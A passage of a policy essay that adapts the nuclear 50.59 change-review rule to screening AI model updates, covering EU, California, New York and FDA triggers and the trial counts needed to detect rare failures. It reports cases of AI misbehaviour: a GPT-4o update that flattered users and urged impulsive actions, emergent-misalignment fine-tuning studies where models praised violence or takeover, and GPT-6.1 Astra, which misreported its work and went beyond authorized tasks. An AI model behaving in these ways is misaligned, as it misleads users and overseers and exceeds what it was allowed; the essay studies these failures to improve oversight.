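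Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, anything a provider does to its model after the main training run is part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider's updates do not create a new model, and its existing duties continue. A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

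To meet that threshold for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modifier would have to use more than 10²⁵, the amount at which the EU presumes that a new model poses a systemic risk. Few modifications come near it, but developers can weaken a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that computing power. The test is useful for deciding who has legal duties toward whom, but it is a poor measure of danger.

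The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, has a better test for model updates. Developers who signed its safety chapter, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, must give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reason to think that something, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident, has materially undermined that explanation. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months, with some exceptions.

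This test starts from the argument for safety, so it can catch an update that changes none of the quantities a developer usually measures. The AI Office receives the report but does not approve it. The office can demand information and order corrections afterwards, as the NRC's inspectors could at San Onofre.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified. They therefore write the test they apply, whereas a reactor owner under 50.59 applies a test that the NRC wrote. California's attorney general can seek penalties if a large developer breaks its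 own framework.

Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Anthropic covers its duties under the California law in a separate document, which Calvin says contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. OpenAI (2026) published its own separate framework for California and the EU in May and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. A developer may therefore have one set of triggers that it can change at will and another that a government can enforce.

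As amended, New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. The two laws take effect at different times.

| Rule | Start |
|---|---|
| EU duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 |
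| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 |
| EU duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software as a medical device if it diagnoses or monitors patients. Its ordinary rule for changes resembles 50.59. The maker of an FDA-cleared device must submit a new application before making a major change to the device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The maker first decides whether a change needs an application. Software that improves with new data could need repeated applications.

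In December 2022, Congress gave makers another option, the predetermined change control plan. The maker includes the plan in its application, and the FDA reviews it with the device. The plan lists the changes the maker intends to make and explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each new version. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another. Once the FDA has authorized the device with its plan, the maker can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

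A 2019 FDA discussion paper that preceded the law gives an example. Software in an intensive care unit monitors signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient shows signs of becoming unstable. The maker expects to reduce false alarms by retraining the software on more patients. Its plan specifies this change and its tests, which must show that the software still detects as many real emergencies. If a retrained version passes, the maker can release it and update the label.

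If retraining also enables the software to predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the maker needs the FDA's review before it can offer that function, however well the new version performs. The plan did not include prediction, and doctors would use a forecast differently from an alarm. A general-purpose developer would find this case hardest, because a retrained language model can gain abilities that nobody listed beforehand.

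A change control plan moves the regulator's work to a point where it can still influence the design. At San Onofre, the NRC's only review before installation covered leakage and pressure limits. Under a change control plan, the regulator would have approved the tests that a new design had to pass, and it might not have accepted a calculation by an untested program. The drawback is that the maker has to know in advance what it wants to change.

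### The triggers by kind

| Kind of trigger | Rules that use it | What the change is compared with | Must an outsider approve first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of change | EU test for companies that modify others' models; the developers' early compute limits | Computing power used for the earlier model | No |
| Elapsed time | Anthropic's Risk Reports; the EU code's six-month updates | The last published or submitted report | No |
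| Measured capability | Anthropic's analyses between reports; thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Models already analyzed, or a fixed threshold | No |
| New use | OpenAI's stages; the EU's and FDA's rules on intended purpose | The access or purpose already reviewed | FDA: yes. EU: for some high-risk systems. OpenAI: no |
| New release | California's transparency reports | The earlier version, by the developer's own definition | No |
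| Incident | OpenAI's pauses in 2026; the EU code | The protections or the safety argument that failed | No |

Section 50.59 provides an agreed baseline and requires outside approval for changes that meet its criteria. Only the FDA's rules do both for AI software generally. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will do both where an independent assessor is involved.

A developer's Risk Report or safeguards report can serve as a baseline, but the developer chooses what goes into it. The EU code comes closer to an agreed baseline because a public body holds a copy of the developer's documents and can object. Such a baseline is useful even without prior approval. When METR and Anthropic assessed the same models differently, both could refer to a written threshold and a dated set of models, which made it possible to say exactly what they disagreed about.

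The eight criteria of 50.59 do not include elapsed time or incidents, because the rule treats an unaltered pump as the same pump, and other NRC rules cover wear and accidents. An AI model that nobody alters can still become riskier as users find new ways around its safeguards or connect it to better tools. Requiring a review after a set time is a crude way to catch this, but it does not depend on anyone noticing a change first.

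## Screening an AI model update, step by step

The triggers now in force determine when a developer should reassess a model, but they don't include steps like those a reactor owner follows under 50.59. No developer or regulator uses the hypothetical procedure below, though much of it comes from published proposals. It applies the 50.59 sequence (baseline, description of the change, screening, evaluation, record) to a model update. A model update here means any change to a released model or to the tools, instructions and permissions it runs with.

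### The baseline

The closest AI equivalent of a safety analysis report is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample claim that a system is safe when it handles text-only inputs from internal data sources and only authorized employees use it. If the developer later lets that system read web pages, the claim no longer applies, even though nobody has retrained the model.

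Lee and colleagues point out that aircraft makers freeze their software after certification, while AI developers keep training, refreshing data and adding tools, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. They describe a proposal by Cârlan and colleagues for "dynamic" safety cases, which link each claim to measurements of the running system and use a partly automated process to revise claims as the system changes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) also treats the safety case as ongoing work, because attackers may find new ways around a model's safeguards even if the model has not changed.

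At most a tenth of the 112 publications connected safety claims to monitoring after release. Google DeepMind's framework allows for updating safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commented that the company could say more about what would make an update necessary.

A baseline that an engineer can screen against would need to record:

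- the exact configuration tested, including the model version, standing instructions, tools, permissions, memory and filters;
- the intended users and uses;
- each kind of failure tested for, the rate found and the number of trials;
- how the developer scored each test, including who or what judged the answers and the pass mark;
- the failures it knows about but did not test for.

The last two items are there because criterion (viii) did not cover San Onofre's flow model, which was undocumented. Similarly, a developer that has never written down how it tests for a particular failure can drop or weaken the test without triggering a review.

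### Describing the change

The engineer then lists everything that differs from the baseline. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, counts new tools, network services, users, tasks and authority policies as relevant changes, along with retraining and incidents. *Update Opacity* (2026) sorts changes by their relevance to the EU's AI Act and includes new training data and changes to human oversight. Some of these changes don't affect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing the whole configuration that the developer will deploy, because memory, tool policies and workflows can change behavior even if the weights stay the same.

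*AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for businesses, advises changing one thing at a time, by first running the new model with the old instructions and then, once that is stable, testing the new instructions separately. The NRC gives inspectors similar advice but makes an exception for changes that depend on one another. Changes to a model's training nearly always fall under that exception because they all act on the same weights, so an update that combines them needs a test of the combination as well as of each change.

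### Screening

Under 50.59, screening turns on whether a change adversely affects a design function. An engineer can often answer from drawings and specifications. Nobody can look at a retrained model's weights and tell whether it will behave worse, so the question would require the very tests that screening is supposed to call for. The screening questions for a model update should be about the kind of change instead:

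1. Does it alter anything that shapes the model's outputs, such as weights, instructions, settings, memory or the data it looks up?
2. Does it alter what an output can do, through tools, permissions, network access or fewer requests for human approval?
3. Does it bring in new users or uses?
4. Does it remove, weaken or move a safeguard or a monitor?
5. Does it alter how the developer tests the model or scores the results?

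The update needs an evaluation if the answer to any of the five questions is yes, and a written reason for skipping one if every answer is no. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) sets a strict standard for such reasons in AI systems that make statistical decisions. Under that standard, someone who changes only the report formatting or logging has to prove that every path to a decision still runs identical code on identical inputs.

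| Update | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New layout for the chat window | Screens out | The model receives and returns the same text |
| Return to the last reviewed version, with its old tools and instructions | Screens out | Like replacing a pump with an identical one |
| One reworded line in the standing instructions | Short evaluation | Question 1 |
| A coding assistant may now run commands without asking | Evaluation | Question 2, with the weights unchanged |
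| A new AI model grades the safety tests | Evaluation | Question 5, although users see no difference |
| A filter that can only block answers | Short evaluation | Question 4, if it replaces another safeguard; otherwise question 1 |

The filter is a borderline case. Under the framework for statistical decisions, a developer needs no new evidence to add a check that can only veto. A chatbot needs a little more care, because a filter that blocks too much may withhold an answer from someone who urgently needs it.

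### Evaluation and record

Evaluation questions can follow the eight criteria fairly closely, with one addition.

| Criteria in 50.59 | Question for a model update |
|---|---|
| (i) and (ii), likelihood | Is any known failure more than minimally more frequent than in the last fully reviewed version? |
| (iii) and (iv), consequences | Could a known failure now do more harm, for example because the model can delete files or spend money? |
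| (v) and (vi), new accidents and malfunctions | Can the model fail in a way that the baseline does not cover? |
| (vii), barrier limits | Does the update reach a fixed capability threshold or disable a safeguard that the safety case relies on? |
| (viii), methods | If a test, judge or pass mark has changed, do the old and new methods give essentially the same result on the same model? |
| None | Has anyone who tried the model raised a concern that the tests do not explain? |

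For the first question, *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests that the developer start by sending a stored set of requests to both versions and counting how often the type of outcome changes, for instance from refusing to answering or from asking a person to acting alone. If the outcome type changes for 150 of 10,000 requests, the drift is 1.5 percent, and someone reads those 150 cases, some of which may be improvements. The count misses requests that the new model still answers, but less well, so the developer has to score the content of the answers as well. *RADE* also recommends a second, fresh set of requests, because a developer that keeps reusing one set may end up tuning the model to it.

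Under 50.59, a change that meets any of the criteria must go to the NRC. AI developers generally have no such body, so they would have to send the change to someone who can refuse the release and does not report to the people who want it. That could be an internal safety group, an outside evaluator or, where the law appoints one, a regulator.

The record should list every update, including those that screened out, with the answers, the reasons and the number of trials behind each rate. Reactor owners don't routinely send the NRC their screened-out changes, but an update log costs much less than a nuclear engineering package, so AI developers could reasonably show an auditor the whole log.

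### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of an update that passed its checks but still failed. On April 24 and 25, the company rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was more sycophantic than the old one. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* described the model as endorsing harmful ideas.

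The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI trains models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. One new signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

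OpenAI ran its usual checks before launch. Automated tests of behavior generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but the launch process did not include a test for it. OpenAI chose to launch based on the favorable results, despite the testers' unease.

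By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then changed its process so that problems such as deception, hallucination and personality can block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. It also added sycophancy tests, gave more weight to hands-on testing, planned optional early trials for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes.

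In the constructed procedure, the answer to the first screening question is yes because the update uses a new reward signal, so the update goes to an evaluation. If the baseline had listed flattery as a known but untested failure, someone would have had to test for it or explain why not. The answer to the last evaluation question is also yes, because the testers were uneasy. This case is a weak test of the procedure, though, because the last question was added partly in response to it.

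OpenAI did review the update, so an earlier or stricter trigger would have added little by itself. The problems were what the review covered and who could stop the launch. The case somewhat resembles that of Edison's engineers, who doubted the steam flow figures but accepted Mitsubishi's answers, though OpenAI's testers had only an impression to go on. An incident trigger finally worked two or three days after release.

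### Small training sets with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a narrow task. The training set had 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as answers expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A model they trained on secure code did not show it.

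How often it happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20 percent on eight questions they selected after seeing interesting answers, but 6 percent on 48 questions they fixed in advance. The 6 percent rate is the better estimate, and it is still far too high for a product.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect with other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They made sets of 6,000 questions in areas such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and paired them with wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any of these sets made it broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously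 wrong ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the training data.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. Misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health answers or 75 percent of the code was bad. Inside the model, they found a pattern of activity associated with toxic characters in its original training text. This pattern grew noticeably stronger with only 5 percent bad data, when the behavioral tests still showed 0 percent misalignment. A developer could use this signal as an early trigger for a safety review, although the researchers already knew which misbehavior they were looking for.

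It is less clear how widespread the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each with different random starting points. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. But in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a small model of about 7 billion weights gave misaligned answers more than 40 percent of the time after training on wrong career, car or education advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that reformatting the training prompts without changing their content could considerably alter the strength of the effect. A developer therefore cannot safely infer from a harmless result with one model and data set that another combination will be harmless.

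The misbehavior tends to come late in training. The models that Schreiber and Goldstein studied had learned about 93 percent of the narrow skill before misalignment appeared. In five of seven cases, the developer could have stopped early, kept at least 90 percent of the skill and avoided the misalignment. This option only helps a developer who tests the model during training on subjects other than the one it is being trained on.

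A compute trigger would have missed all of these experiments, because training on 6,000 examples takes very little compute compared with the original training run. A capability trigger would probably have missed them too, since the models did not need to become more capable. The trigger has to be "any further training", and the evaluation has to include questions far from the training subject. It also needs a control, a copy of the model trained on the same prompts with good answers, to separate the effect of bad content from the effect of training itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built this way, with 3,202 test items in eight categories such as deception, dangerous content and discrimination. It found that two models could misbehave at nearly the same overall rate but in quite different ways, so an update could make one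 category worse without changing the overall score.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorized. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorization and how it reported its work. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

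Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the new model was better on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. OpenAI therefore had to choose between a more persistent model and one that stops when it should, a tradeoff that a single average score might have hidden. Under 50.59, an owner may not offset a loss on one criterion with a gain on another, and OpenAI's decision followed the same logic.

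Here, a release trigger and a comparison against the previous version were enough to catch the problem. This is the most encouraging of the three cases, because the company found the problem itself and gave up a planned launch. But the public account comes mostly from one interview with *The Wall Street Journal* and includes no rates or numbers of trials, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model was slightly or much worse than its predecessor. A release trigger also did not cover the risk to OpenAI's own systems while its staff were training and testing the model.

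| Case | Trigger that leads to a review | What the review must contain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Any further training; OpenAI did review it | A flattery test, or testers who can block a launch |
| Fine-tuning on bad code or advice | Any further training, however little | Questions outside the training subject, and a control model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | New release | The same tests on the old and new versions |

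### Counting rare failures

"More than minimal" is harder to measure for a model than the guidance for reactors suggests. Suppose a model fails in 0.1 percent of trials and an update doubles that to 0.2 percent. A factor of two is the increase that NEI would tolerate for a component. The usual formula for the number of trials needed on each version is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

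Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, which means that the test reports a difference only 5 percent of the time when there is none. For 80 percent power, z₂ is 0.84, which means that the test detects a real doubling four times out of five. The first factor comes to about 7.85, the bracket to 0.002995 and the last term to 0.000001, so n is about 23,500. (A developer that only wants to detect increases can use a one-sided test, which takes about 18,500.)

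When the old failure rate is low, the number of trials required is about 23.5 divided by that rate, so a rate ten times lower requires ten times as many trials.

| Old rate | New rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 23.5 million |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.65 million |

The last row is the 10 percent increase that NEI allows for accident frequency. Hardly anyone could detect that in a model.

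Published tests are much smaller. The smallest doubling that Schreiber and Goldstein could reliably detect with 720 answers per model is from about 3 percent to 6 percent. For Domingues and colleagues, who used 3,202 items, it is from about 0.7 percent to 1.5 percent overall, and from about 5 percent to 11 percent within one category of some 400 items. They sample ten answers to each free-form prompt, which helps, but ten answers to one question provide less information than one answer to each of ten questions.

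NEI's guidance is dangerous here because it counts an increase only if it is "discernable". A developer that runs 500 trials on a model with a failure rate of 0.1 percent will see no failures 61 percent of the time. If the rate doubles, the developer will still see none 37 percent of the time. By NEI's standard, nobody could then reasonably conclude that anything had changed, and the smaller the test, the easier it is to pass. The procedure should therefore require the developer to show that the rate has not risen past the limit. A test that finds no failures in n trials shows only that the rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, or about 1 in 8,000 after 23,500 trials.

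A severe failure may matter at one in a million, and direct counting can't reach that. Developers have some alternatives:

- Choose prompts that provoke the failure, so that it happens often enough to compare versions. The result shows which version is worse under pressure, though not how often either will fail in ordinary use.
- Count milder events that tend to come before the severe one, such as an agent trying a door it has no permission to open, whether or not it gets through.
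- Watch internal signals like the one Wang and colleagues found.
- Release to a small share of users first. A service with a million conversations a day collects 25,000 from 2.5 percent of them in one day. That is fine for failures that the developer can afford to let happen and is able to recognize. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update included real users, but it measured whether they liked the answers.

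The formula also shows why the baseline should be the last fully reviewed version. Suppose ten updates in a row each raise the failure rate by a fifth, starting from 0.1 percent. Detecting any one of those increases would take around 430,000 trials. After the tenth update, the rate is 0.62 percent, more than six times the original. Roughly 2,000 trials on the first and last versions would probably reveal that difference.

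### How well the nuclear parallel holds

Three problems carry over from reactors to AI models: undocumented methods go unreviewed, minimal changes add up, and the party making a change can design it to avoid triggering a review, as Edison asked its bidders to do. A developer could split one large update into several that each look immaterial, or keep a training run just below a compute limit.

Shaping can be accidental. If a team trains twenty candidate versions and ships the one with the best safety scores, some of that version's advantage is luck, and the scores overstate how safe it is. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* therefore calls for evaluating a new version independently of the scores used to select it. The closest equivalent for reactors would be to prevent the designer from choosing which calculation the NRC sees.

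The parallel is also weaker because models undergo large changes much more often than reactors do, though they don't undergo small changes more often. An average reactor goes through hundreds of screenings a year, but most are for local changes, such as to a relay or a valve motor. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, or about one every ten weeks. Retraining changes the whole model, so each update was more like replacing a reactor's steam generators.

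The second difference is more serious. Criterion (vi) works because engineers can predict what a failed tube will do, whatever made it fail. Lee and colleagues note that developers discover what a model can do after training it. No list of failures made before 2025 would have included a model that writes insecure code and then praises violence. Testers can check whether a model fails in a new way, but a negative result means only that they did not find a new failure.

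Test methods for AI models are also less settled. NRC officials argued about Edison's switch between two stress programs even though the results nearly matched. AI developers often use one model to grade another's answers. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two such judges score the same 100 answers, the judges' agreement was moderate, at 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Domingues and colleagues cite work showing that reported misalignment rates shift substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with a different judge or pass mark. "Essentially the same" therefore has no agreed meaning for these test results, so the developer should run both the old and new methods on the same model version before relying on the new method.

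Another difference from the reactor case affects companies that build products on somebody else's model. Edison controlled its own plant and knew when it was changing something, but a hospital or bank that uses a model over the internet may get an updated version without notice, and then it cannot screen the change. It can ask for a fixed version in its contract or rerun its own tests on a schedule.

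### Would review slow down safety fixes?

Safety fixes are model updates too, and some are urgent. When OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's instructions on a Sunday night, it changed the behavior of a widely used model, presumably without a full round of tests, but waiting would have left users with the worse version for longer. A developer that learns of a new way around its safeguards may need to respond within hours. If every fix had to pass a long review, developers would probably save fixes up and release them together in larger updates that are harder to examine. Reactor owners made a similar complaint before the NRC rewrote 50.59 in 1999.

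The objection is strong against a rule that treats every update alike, but 50.59 doesn't, and a rule for models shouldn't either. Going back to a reviewed version screens out, meaning it needs no full evaluation, so OpenAI could have started its rollback at once. An urgent fix that changes the model's behavior could go out first, with the reason recorded and the evaluation due within a few days. The NRC has a comparable exception for emergency amendments. If a developer used the urgent route every week, an auditor could see that and question it.

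Most updates would not need a full review either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation for changes to core behavior or authority. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), written for makers of medical AI, is stricter and calls for rerunning the original measurements after any modification, though not for rebuilding the whole evaluation. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a developer can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about the unchanged parts of a system, but needs new evidence about the model's outputs when the version tested has changed materially. If models are replaced too quickly to collect that evidence, the proposed use may be impractical, and the old evidence still doesn't apply.

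Fixes also need checking because they can hide a problem without removing it. Domingues and colleagues point to treatments for emergent misalignment that leave a model able to pass standard tests, but it misbehaves again when a prompt resembles the original training.

The remaining testing time depends on the kind of test. Short questions are quick to run, and Schreiber and Goldstein scored more than a million answers for one paper. The failures that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra take longer to count, because a model has to work through a long task before it can overstep its authority. If each trial takes an hour, 23,500 trials on a thousand parallel copies take about a day, plus another day for the old version if nobody has kept comparable results. That delay is acceptable for a release planned months ahead but too long for a Sunday-night fix.
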